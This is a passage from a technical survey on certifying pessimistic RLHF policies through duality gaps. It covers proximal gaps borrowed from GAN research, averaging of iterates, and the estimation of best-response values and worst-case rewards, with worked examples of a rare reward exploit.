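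They also tested trained networks. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000. They did this with three kinds of GAN on two image datasets, and in all six cases the generator's objective improved rapidly while its images lost their quality. In duality-gap terms, the extra training produced a sizeable gain for the generator but left it useless. This is strong evidence that a large policy-side gap can coexist with a good model.

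Their remedy is to let the discriminator adjust while the generator searches. If $V(G, D)$ is the objective, which the generator $G$ minimises and the discriminator $D$ maximises, they define

$$V_\lambda(G, D) = \max_{D'}\Big[\,V(G, D') - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|D' - D\|^2\Big].$$

The discriminator may move away from $D$, with a penalty set by $\lambda$. A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with this new objective. For every $\lambda$, its generator has the best worst case. If $\lambda$ is infinite, the discriminator cannot move, so the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If $\lambda = 0$, the discriminator can move freely, and only the Stackelberg condition remains. A pair that is an equilibrium for one $\lambda$ is also an equilibrium for every smaller one. When Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the freezing test with $\lambda = 0.1$, the objective changed little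 and the images kept their quality.

### The proximal duality gap

Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, turned this idea into a measure:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\lambda(G, D) = \max_{D'} V(G, D') - \min_{G'} V_\lambda(G', D).$$

They omit the factor of one half in the penalty, so their $\lambda$ is half as large for the same penalty. The discriminator's search is the same as in the plain gap. The generator's search now has an inner loop in which the discriminator takes several steps to re-optimise near its frozen state before each generator update.

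For the GANs they consider, the objective against the best discriminator measures a divergence between the real and generated distributions. They prove that the proximal gap is at least this divergence minus the smallest divergence that any generator in the class can achieve. That difference is the generator's exploitability, so the theorem is the GAN counterpart of $\mathrm{Expl} \le \mathrm{Gap}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the proximal gap is zero whenever the generator reproduces the data exactly, and if it is zero for some $\lambda$, it is zero for every smaller one. They also derive an upper bound on the gap in terms of the divergence, which holds only if the re-optimised discriminator stays close to the frozen one.

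Sidheekh and colleagues computed both gaps throughout the training of a Wasserstein GAN and correlated them with two standard measures of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the inception score (IS). FID falls as images improve and IS rises, so a useful gap should correlate positively with FID and negatively with IS.

| Dataset | FID, plain gap | FID, proximal gap | IS, plain gap | IS, proximal gap |
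|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.845 | 0.957 | −0.752 | −0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.213 | 0.738 | −0.368 | −0.854 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.263 | 0.699 | −0.213 | −0.524 |

The proximal gap correlates more strongly with FID than the plain gap does in every comparison, and by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. However, these correlations are measured during training, and any quantity that falls steadily during a successful run would correlate with FID. They show that the proximal gap tracks progress better than the plain gap, but not how well it would rank finished models.

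Varying $\lambda$ gives more direct evidence about the cause. At the end of training, the proximal gap was close to zero on all three datasets for $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 1. It rose sharply on CIFAR-10 and CelebA once $\lambda$ passed about 10, but stayed low on MNIST until about 10,000. Sidheekh and colleagues take this as a sign that the MNIST model was closer to a Nash equilibrium, which would also explain why the plain gap worked fairly well there.

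### A proximal gap for the pessimistic game

Neither GAN paper deals with reward models, and the adaptation below does not come from either of them. Let the reward re-optimise near $\hat r$ while the search for a better policy is under way:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\lambda(\hat\pi, \hat r) = \max_{\pi'}\min_{r\in C}\Big[J(\pi', r) + \lambda\,\|r - \hat r\|^2\Big] - \min_{r'\in C} J(\hat\pi, r').$$

The distance should ignore constants that shift all rewards for a prompt equally, since the preference data ignore them too. At $\lambda = 0$ the first term is $V^*$ and the measure equals the policy's exploitability. As $\lambda$ grows, the reward can move less and less, and the measure approaches the plain gap. In between, it can only rise with $\lambda$, so for any $\hat r$ in $C$

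$$\mathrm{Expl}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathrm{Gap}_\lambda(\hat\pi, \hat r) \;\le\; \mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi, \hat r).$$

In the two-member game, the pessimistic policy with $\hat\theta = 0.8$ has a plain gap of 0.085. If distance is the difference in $\theta$, the proximal gap is also 0.085 for $\lambda$ above about 0.9, but falls to 0.067 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and to 0.017 at $\lambda = 0.1$. It reaches zero only at $\lambda = 0$, because the adversary has to move all the way to the other member and incurs a penalty for that move at any positive $\lambda$.

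A small $\lambda$ gives a tighter bound but makes the search harder. At $\lambda = 0$, the developer has to solve the max-min problem again to evaluate one policy. Sidheekh and colleagues report that the computation also becomes infeasible for GANs as $\lambda$ approaches zero. For an ensemble, averaging the rewards is simpler and can reduce the gap to zero.

### Last iterates and averages

Even when $\overline V = V^*$, the frozen reward can have a large excess if the players are still circling the solution when training stops. Consider again the game with payoff $J = d\,(p - \tfrac12)$ and no KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability of one response and the adversary chooses $d$ between −1 and 1. The gap of any pair is

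$$\mathrm{Gap} = |p - \tfrac12| + \tfrac12|d|,$$

and the exploitability is $|p - \tfrac12|$. With very small steps the players move around the point $p = \tfrac12$, $d = 0$ in an almost perfect circle. If its radius is 0.4, the policy passes through $p = \tfrac12$ twice per lap, each time with $d$ at 0.4 or −0.4. At those moments the policy is exactly the pessimistic one and the gap is 0.2. A quarter of a lap later the policy is at 0.9 or 0.1 and the gap is 0.4, all of it exploitability.

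The averages over a full lap are $p = \tfrac12$ and $d = 0$, with a gap of zero. This holds more generally. Let $\bar\pi$ and $\bar r$ be the averages of the policies $\pi_t$ and rewards $r_t$ over $T$ rounds. Since $J$ is linear in the reward and concave in the policy,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\pi, \bar r) \le \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} \frac1T\sum_t J(\pi', r_t) - \frac1T\sum_t J(\pi_t, r_t)}_{\text{policy's average regret}} + \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t J(\pi_t, r_t) - \min_{r'\in C}\frac1T\sum_t J(\pi_t, r')}_{\text{adversary's average regret}}.$$

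A player's average regret is how much more it could have gained per round by using the best single strategy throughout. If both players' average regrets go to zero, so does the gap of their average strategies, even if the players never converge. Averaging over time also produces the mixtures needed for an ensemble. For example, a run that spends half its rounds at $\theta = 0.2$ and half at $\theta = 0.8$ has an average reward of $\theta = 0.5$, the mixture that closed the gap in the two-member game.

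The average policy is the random choice among saved checkpoints described earlier. Because response probabilities are not linear in the weights, averaging the checkpoints' weights gives a different model, which the inequality does not cover. The average reward for a response is the mean of its scores from the saved reward models.

Serving a mixture means storing many language models, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a reason to look for methods whose last policy converges. The paper studies a game in which two language models each try to produce the response that a preference model ranks higher. Mirror descent, a standard method for such games, cycles around the equilibrium. Adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy makes the last iterate converge, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per step. The penalty also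 moves the equilibrium, so the method periodically resets the reference to the latest policy. Pessimistic RLHF doesn't need these resets because it already counts the KL penalty as part of the payoff. But the convergence proof doesn't cover the pessimistic game, because it requires a penalty on both players and the KL penalty applies only to the policy.

The game in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) is closer in this respect. Only the policy has a KL penalty, and the payoff is linear in the adversary's choice of multipliers, which are the weights on a few safety constraints. Li, Ju and Shroff's "optimistic" method corrects each update with a prediction of the next gradient. They prove that the last iterate converges to the solution if the policy can be any distribution, and to a neighbourhood of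 the solution if the policy is a neural network with limited estimation errors. In a two-response example with a KL weight of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, standard updates kept oscillating while the optimistic ones settled.

They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model for helpfulness under a safety constraint, and the optimistic version scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. They deliberately used step sizes that make the standard method unstable, so the result is better evidence of robustness to poor settings than of an advantage over a well-tuned run. An adversary with a few multipliers is also much simpler than a reward model with billions of parameters.

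Formenti and colleagues prove fast last-iterate convergence for their game between two language models when both have KL penalties and the algorithm stores every response probability in a table. The follower receives each of the leader's responses before it acts, so its best reply doesn't depend on how often the leader gives that response. The follower can therefore converge on its own, and the leader then optimizes against a fixed follower. A reward adversary has to respond to the whole policy, so the policy and the adversary can each keep changing in response to the other.

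None of these proofs covers a neural reward model that trains against a language model within a confidence set, so a developer has to assume that the last policy and reward may still be circling. The developer can still evaluate the last policy without averaging policies, by using the average of the saved rewards as its certificate. In the circling game, that average is $d = 0$ and gives a bound of $|p - \tfrac12|$. This bound equals the exploitability, which is 0 when the policy stops at $p = \tfrac12$ and 0.4 when it stops at $p = 0.9$.

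## Computing the best-response policy against the frozen reward

Computing the duality gap or any certificate requires the highest payoff any policy can earn against a fixed reward. In a two-response game, this takes simple arithmetic. A language model has too many possible responses to enumerate, but the KL penalty gives the best-response policy an exact formula in which only the normalizing constant for each prompt is hard to compute.

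### The closed form and the KL identity

Take a single prompt and leave out the baseline term, which is the same for every policy. Define

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}\big], \qquad \pi_{\hat r}(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The policy $\pi_{\hat r}$ starts from the reference probabilities and shifts them towards responses with high rewards. Dividing by $Z$ makes the result add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\hat r(a) = \beta\log Z + \beta\log\big[\pi_{\hat r}(a)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\big]$. If we substitute this into the payoff of an arbitrary policy $\pi$, the reference policy cancels:

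$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r}).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_{\hat r}$. So $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the unique best response and $\beta\log Z$ is its value. Setting $\pi = \hat\pi$ and averaging over prompts gives

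$$\text{policy-side gap} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r})\big].$$

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the single-prompt identity for every distribution $\pi$. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) concludes from the identity that achieving a near-optimal payoff is equivalent to sampling approximately from $\pi_{\hat r}$. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the identity for sequential decisions, where the divergences at successive steps add up. A language model makes one such decision per token, so an average divergence from the best response of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens.

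The divergence is not directly computable because $\pi_{\hat r}$ contains $Z$, so a developer can instead compute the gap as $\beta\log Z$ minus the payoff of $\hat\pi$. The payoff is easy to estimate by sampling responses from $\hat\pi$ and averaging $\hat r - \beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, since the developer can compute the probability of any response under both language models, but $\log Z$ is hard to estimate. When using $\beta\log Z$ in the full duality gap, the developer also has to subtract the baseline's expected reward under $\hat r$, because that term does not cancel against the payoff under a different reward.

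Liu and colleagues' practical algorithm uses the closed form in reverse. It trains only a policy and defines the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a per-prompt constant. The policy is therefore a best response to its own implied reward throughout training, so its policy-side gap is always zero. For such methods, the whole duality gap is on the reward side.

### Weak penalties

As $\beta$ shrinks, $\beta\log Z$ approaches the highest reward of any response that the reference policy can produce. At $\beta = 0$ the closed form no longer applies. A best response is then any policy that always gives a highest-scoring response, and the policy-side gap is the maximum reward minus the average reward of $\hat\pi$. Computing this gap requires searching for the maximum instead of estimating an average. Xu and colleagues, who drop the penalty, return the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled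 responses. No other way of choosing among those samples would score higher, but a policy that isn't limited to them might.

A very small positive $\beta$ causes much the same difficulty. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions. Its cumulative loss grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds when the penalty is strong, but as the square root of the number of rounds when the penalty is weak, as it would with no penalty. The rates differ because a strong penalty reduces the loss from small errors. If a policy is the best response to a reward that differs from $\hat r$ by an error $f$ much smaller than $\beta$, its policy-side gap is about $\mathrm{Var}(f)/2\beta$, which is quadratic in the error. Once $f$ exceeds $\beta$, the gap can be about as large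 as the error.

### Estimating the value from reference samples

Because $Z$ is an average over the reference policy, the obvious method is to draw $K$ responses $a_1,\dots,a_K$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and compute

$$\hat V_K = \beta\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{\hat r(a_i)/\beta}\right).$$

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen et al., 2025) uses this estimate to train models on mathematics problems. Its method, A\*-PO, estimates the best-response value of each training problem once, from eight samples of the reference policy, and then fits the policy to those values by regression. The sampling needs no gradients, so it is fast and easy to run in parallel.

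The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality $\hat V_K$ is too low on average. A second-order expansion gives the size of the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_K] \approx \beta\log Z - \frac{\beta}{2K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(e^{\hat r/\beta}\big)}{Z^2} = \beta\log Z - \frac{\beta}{2K}\,\chi^2(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

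Here $\chi^2$ is the variance of the ratio $\pi_{\hat r}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the reference policy. *On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (Cherief-Abdellatif, Douc and colleagues, 2025) reviews this expansion, whose remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$ if the exponentiated rewards have enough finite moments. It also cites a proof that the expected estimate never decreases as $K$ grows.

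An estimate that is too low makes the policy look closer to a best response than it is. In the earlier two-response game with $\hat\theta = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the $\chi^2$ divergence is only 0.039. With eight samples per prompt, the bias is about 0.0012, so the policy-side gap of 0.011 is underestimated by about a tenth. Adding more prompts does not reduce the bias, because each prompt's estimate is biased downward. Reducing it requires more samples per prompt or better-placed ones.

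A\*-PO can estimate values from eight samples partly because it uses a large $\beta$ to do so. Brantley and colleagues give a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and they use $\beta = 0.5$ to estimate the values but $\beta = 0.001$ to train the policy. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, eight samples contain no correct answer 92% of the time, and the estimated value is then 0. The true value is 0.03 at $\beta = 0.5$, so the error is small, but at $\beta = 0.001$ the true value is 0.995 and the error is large. In their tests, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark stopped improving at around eight samples, which is evidence that the values estimated at $\beta = 0.5$ are good enough for training. A gap estimate has to use the $\beta$ of the payoff itself, so it cannot rely on eight samples being enough.

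### A rare exploit

Suppose the frozen reward has a flaw. One response, to which the reference policy gives a probability of 0.0001, has reward 10, and all others have reward 0. With $\beta = 1$,

$$\log Z = \log\big(0.9999 + 0.0001\,e^{10}\big) = \log 3.20 = 1.16.$$

The best-response policy gives the flawed response 69% of the time. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.001, so its policy-side gap is also 1.16.

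In 99% of cases, a sample of 100 reference responses contains no exploit, so every sampled reward is 0 and so is the estimate. In nearly all the other cases, the sample contains the exploit once and the estimate is $\log\big[(99 + e^{10})/100\big] = 5.40$. The average estimate is 0.05. The second-order formula is useless at this sample size because the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 4,730, and the formula predicts a bias of 24, more than the true value.

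A rare response's effect on the value depends on its probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. In this example, an exploit with reward 5 would add only 0.015 to the value, so missing it would be harmless. Halving $\beta$ makes the original exploit matter more, raising the best-response value from 1.16 to 5.39. Overoptimization is a problem of rare responses with very high learned rewards, so these are the most important responses for a gap estimate to include.

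### How many samples are enough

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution with samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that it needs roughly $\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$ samples when the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_{\hat r}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays close to its mean, which is the KL divergence. The exploit example does not meet this condition, because the mean is 5.71 but the log ratio is 8.84 for the exploit and −1.16 for every other response. The formula would give about 300 samples, and that many miss the exploit 97% of the time.

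*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a convergence condition that does not rely on the mean. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the estimate converges if and only if the ratio at a random draw from the target distribution becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. The best response, which is the target here, gives the exploit more than half the time, and the ratio there is 6,878, so the number of samples must be much larger than 6,878. At 10,000 samples per prompt, an evaluation on 1,000 prompts would need ten million responses.

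You can't tell from the samples alone that there are too few of them. If all 100 rewards are 0, the standard error computed from them is also 0, so the estimate looks perfectly precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a stopping rule based on the sample variance will probably accept the estimate by some sample size that is the same for every problem, however hard. They propose measuring the largest sample's share of the total weight, averaged over many repetitions. This is a better test, but they also give a counterexample with one rare, heavy point, which has the same structure as the exploit.

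Response length makes coverage worse. Rohatgi and colleagues compare the largest ratio $\pi_{\hat r}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for a whole response with the largest ratio for a single token. Even if no token becomes more than twice as likely under the best-response policy, a response of $H$ tokens can become $2^H$ times as likely. Generating one token at a time avoids this problem if an exact value function is available to predict how each partial response will turn out. The errors in a learned value function can accumulate. In one of their examples, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the value function is correct except that it lags one token behind. The resulting policy is no better than the reference policy and falls short of the best payoff by at least 0.1.

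### Training a policy against the frozen reward

The developer can train a new policy $\pi'$ against $\hat r$ instead of sampling passively, using the same $\beta$ and keeping the reward fixed. Researchers do the same in games too large to solve. By the KL identity, the payoff of $\pi'$ is below the best-response value by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r})$, so the payoff is a lower bound on that value however badly the training went. The developer should evaluate the payoff on newly sampled responses, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured payoff and reporting that same measurement favours lucky samples and can push the result above the true value.

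Training has an advantage over passive sampling because each update on an exploit makes that exploit more likely. A run that draws 50,000 responses from a policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would find the exploit in the example about five times. Similar but less extreme responses may also have slightly raised rewards, which would give training a path towards the exploit.

Even so, trained policies can fall well short of the best response. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, using small language models and target distributions for which they could determine $\log Z$ accurately. They trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\hat r})$ was 0.98 when the target was toxic stories and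 1.04 when it was one-star product reviews. It averaged 19.4 in a harder task, where a single model wrote passages leading up to many different given endings. Multiplying these figures by $\beta$ gives the error in the best-response value. The models are far smaller than current ones, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over, but the results show that a training run can end far from the best response without any visible sign.

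The result also depends on the starting policy. Starting from $\hat\pi$ takes little compute and quickly reveals any improvement close to the current policy. But adversarial training may have made some responses extremely unlikely under $\hat\pi$, including old exploits that an earlier adversary penalized and $\hat r$ now rewards again. Reinforcement learning from $\hat\pi$ would rarely sample them. Starting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ takes longer but is more likely to find them. Since both runs give lower bounds, a developer with enough compute for both should choose the better policy on one set of samples and evaluate it on another.

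The trained policy is also a good source of samples for estimating $Z$. If the responses come from some policy $q$ instead of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, reweighting them corrects for the change:

$$\hat V_K^{\,q} = \beta\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)\,e^{\hat r(a_i)/\beta}}{q(a_i)}\right), \qquad a_i\sim q.$$

With $K = 1$, the expected value of this estimate is the payoff of $q$. With larger $K$, it rises towards $\beta\log Z$, as long as $q$ can produce every response that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can. Suppose training against the flawed reward produced a policy that gives the exploit half the time and otherwise answers like the reference policy. Its payoff is 1.09. Reweighting 100 of its responses gives an estimate of 1.16, with a standard error of about 0.04, whereas using 100 reference responses nearly always gives 0.

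An estimate of the best-response value from reference samples can fall below the payoff of $\hat\pi$, which makes the estimated policy-side gap negative. If $\hat\pi$ were already the best response in the exploit example, its payoff would be 1.16, but the usual estimate would be 0. The true policy-side gap cannot be negative, so a clearly negative estimate means the search was too weak.

### Checking whether the score is constant

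A developer can also test whether $\hat\pi$ is a best response without estimating $Z$. Define the adjusted score of a response as

$$s(a) = \hat r(a) - \beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} = \beta\log Z + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\hat r}(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}.$$

If $\hat\pi = \pi_{\hat r}$, the last term vanishes and every response to the prompt has the same score, $\beta\log Z$. If two responses have different scores, $\hat\pi$ is not a best response, and moving probability towards the higher-scoring one would improve the policy's payoff. The test uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary level of the reward does not affect it.

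The spread of the scores also indicates the size of the gap. Rewriting $Z$ as an average over $\hat\pi$, which is valid if $\hat\pi$ can produce every response that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can, gives, for one prompt,

$$\text{policy-side gap} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\Big[e^{(s(a)-\bar s)/\beta}\Big] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(s)}{2\beta},$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean score under $\hat\pi$ and the approximation holds when the scores vary by much less than $\beta$. In the two-response game with $\hat\pi = (0.7, 0.3)$ and $\hat\theta = 0.6$, the scores are 0.432 and 0.655. The variance formula gives 0.0105, close to the exact gap of 0.0111. Zhang uses the same condition as a training objective. The method fits the log ratio to the reward by least squares with a free constant for each prompt, and the resulting loss is the variance of the adjusted score divided by $2\beta$.

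Zhang's proof that zero loss identifies the best-response policy requires a sampling distribution that covers every possible response. Without full coverage, the score can be constant even when the policy is not the best response. Suppose $\hat\pi$ is the best-response policy $\pi_{\hat r}$ restricted to a set of responses $S$ and renormalized. Then the score is constant on every response sampled from $\hat\pi$, but the true gap is $\beta\log\big[1/\pi_{\hat r}(S)\big]$. If $S$ contains every response except the exploit, $\pi_{\hat r}(S)$ is 0.31 and the gap is 1.16.

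The developer can also score responses from other sources, such as the reference policy, earlier checkpoints or a policy trained against $\hat r$. The score can be computed for any text, even text that $\hat\pi$ would almost never write. A single response with a much higher score disproves optimality, but equal scores on any finite number of responses don't prove it.

### Bounding the value from above

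All the estimates so far tend to be too low when the search is poor. An upper bound would show how far too low they might be. The most direct one is the average reward of samples from the best response $\pi_{\hat r}$. This average leaves out the KL penalty, so it exceeds $\beta\log Z$ by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. In the exploit example the bound is 6.88, which is valid but loose.

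Zhao and colleagues get tighter bounds with bidirectional Monte Carlo. In its simplest form, the developer draws one response from $\pi_{\hat r}$ and $K-1$ from the usual sampling policy, and then applies the same log-mean formula to the whole batch. Write $\hat Z$ for the batch's average weight. Including one response from the best-response policy makes each possible batch more likely in proportion to its own $\hat Z$, so the expected logarithm becomes

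$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat Z}{Z}\log\hat Z\right] = \log Z + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat Z}{Z}\log\frac{\hat Z}{Z}\right] \ge \log Z,$$

with both expectations over ordinary batches. The last term is a KL divergence, and it shrinks to zero as $K$ grows. The expected lower and upper bounds for the exploit, using the reference policy as the sampling policy, are as follows.

| Samples $K$ | Chance that reference samples miss the exploit | Expected lower bound | Expected upper bound |
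|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.05 | 3.73 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.91 | 1.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 1.14 | 1.19 |

At 100 samples, the distance between the bounds shows a problem that the lower estimate alone would not. When the samples come from the trained policy that gives the exploit half the time, 100 of them are enough to bring the two expected bounds within about 0.002 of each other.

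The upper bound requires an exact sample from $\pi_{\hat r}$, which is hard to get. Rejection sampling can provide one if the developer knows a ceiling $R$ on the reward. It draws a response from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, accepts it with probability $e^{(\hat r(a)-R)/\beta}$, and otherwise tries again. The expected number of attempts per accepted response is $e^{R/\beta}/Z$, which is 6,878 in the exploit example with $R = 10$. A looser ceiling of 12 would multiply that by more than seven. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, where the target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

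Exact samples are easy to get when the task is to write a passage that leads up to a given ending. The base model writes a passage and its ending together, so the passage is an exact sample for that ending. This method doesn't work for a learned reward. A developer also can't safely substitute a response from a policy trained to be close to $\pi_{\hat r}$. If that policy never found the exploit, the supposed upper bound will usually be 0, like the lower bound, and their agreement will look like proof that the estimate is accurate.

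For longer responses, Zhao and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many partial responses in parallel, then copies some and drops others based on a learned prediction of how each will end. The estimate of $Z$ is unbiased even if the prediction is poor, so its logarithm is, on average, a lower bound on $\log Z$. In the toxic-story test, ordinary sampling from the base model usually found no qualifying story, while sampling guided by the learned predictions gave tight bounds with far fewer attempts. The upper bound still requires an exact sample.

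A cruder upper bound on the best-response value needs only reference samples and the reward ceiling $R$. If a kind of response never appears in $K$ samples, then at 95% confidence the reference policy produces it with probability below $3/K$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same calculation to show that a response with probability at least $3/N$ has a more than 95% chance of appearing in $N$ samples. Suppose every sampled reward is 0 and $R = 10$. With $\beta = 1$, 100 samples put the best-response value below about 6.5, and 100,000 samples put it below about 0.5, both at 95% confidence.

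*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* studies what happens when a developer deploys the highest-scoring of $N$ responses. In a problem constructed to be difficult, the shortfall in true reward grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt N$ times the reward model's error, because a larger search finds more of the errors. A search used to estimate the gap is meant to find these errors, because the payoff is $\hat r$ itself. A response that a person would dislike still counts in full towards the best-response value.

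## Computing the worst-case reward against the frozen policy

The other half of the duality gap requires the lowest payoff that any reward in the confidence set gives the frozen policy. Since $\hat\pi$ no longer changes, its KL penalty is a constant, and the adversary only has to minimise the policy's average margin over the baseline,

$$m(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;a\sim\hat\pi,\;b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big].$$

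Estimating the margin for a given reward requires only samples from two language models. The hard part is searching the confidence set, which has a simple shape for linear rewards but an unknown shape for neural ones.

### Why the margin needs a baseline

Without the baseline, the adversary could lower every score and fit the data equally well. The margin subtracts the baseline, so any amount $c(x)$ added to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ cancels.

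The cancellation requires both responses to answer the same prompt. If a developer samples the policy on one set of prompts and the baseline on another, the adversary can lower all scores on the first set and raise all scores on the second without increasing the data loss.

Any baseline makes the constants cancel, but the data should cover the baseline's responses. Otherwise, the adversary can lower the margin by raising the scores of those responses. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two responses in each comparison, while Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses. The choice of baseline affects which reward is worst, so gaps computed with different baselines are not comparable.

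### Responses that the data do not cover

Subtracting a baseline does not by itself keep the worst case finite when a response $c$ appears in no comparison. Raising $r(x,c)$ by one unit changes the margin on prompt $x$ by $\hat\pi(c\mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(c\mid x)$. If rewards are unbounded and the adversary can set each one separately, the worst case is minus infinity whenever these two probabilities differ.

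In the earlier example, the data contain one comparison, $a$ beat $b$, and the baseline always answers $a$. If the frozen policy answers $a$ 98% of the time and $b$ and $c$ 1% each, and rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the worst case is again $r(a)=R$ and $r(b)=r(c)=0$. The margin is then $-0.02R$, which is −0.2 for $R=10$ and −2 for $R=100$.

Theoretical papers routinely assume such a limit, but it largely determines the answer for uncovered responses. A developer who reports a gap should therefore report the limit too. In practice, the adversary also has less freedom than in this example, because changing a reward model's score for one response also changes its scores for similar responses, some of which are in the data.

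### Linear rewards and the ellipsoid

A linear reward makes this dependence between scores explicit. Let $r_\theta(x,a) = \theta^\top\phi(x,a)$ with known features $\phi$. The margin is then $\theta^\top\bar\phi$, where

$$\bar\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;a\sim\hat\pi,\;b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)\big]$$

is the difference in mean features between policy and baseline. Zhu and colleagues measure what the comparisons cover with the matrix

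$$\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad d_i = \phi(x_i,a_i^+)-\phi(x_i,a_i^-),$$

where the small constant $\lambda$ makes it invertible. Their confidence set is the ellipsoid of all $\theta$ with $(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{MLE}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{MLE}}) \le \rho^2$.

The likelihood threshold produces nearly the same shape. Near its minimum, the data loss rises by about $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{MLE}})^\top H(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{MLE}})$, where $H$ is the average of $d_i d_i^\top$ with each comparison weighted by at most ¼. A slack of $\zeta/N$ therefore gives an ellipsoid with $H$ in place of $\Sigma$ and radius $\rho = \sqrt{2\zeta/N}$.

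To find the worst parameter, write $\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{MLE}} + \Sigma^{-1/2}u$. The ellipsoid becomes a ball, $\|u\|\le\rho$, and the margin becomes

$$\theta^\top\bar\phi = \theta_{\mathrm{MLE}}^\top\bar\phi + u^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}\bar\phi.$$

The lowest value comes from pointing $u$ directly away from $\Sigma^{-1/2}\bar\phi$ and making it as long as possible. With $\|\bar\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{\bar\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi}$, the result is

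$$\theta_{\mathrm{worst}} = \theta_{\mathrm{MLE}} - \rho\,\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi}{\|\bar\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}}, \qquad \min_{\theta}\,\theta^\top\bar\phi = \theta_{\mathrm{MLE}}^\top\bar\phi - \rho\,\|\bar\phi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The worst case is thus the ordinary estimate minus a penalty. Suppose there are two features, $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and $\rho = 0.1$. A policy with $\bar\phi = (0.3, 0.1)$ differs from the baseline mainly in the first feature. But the squared norm is $0.09 + 1 = 1.09$, and over 90% of it comes from the second feature, which varies little across the comparisons. The penalty is $0.1\sqrt{1.09} \approx 0.104$.

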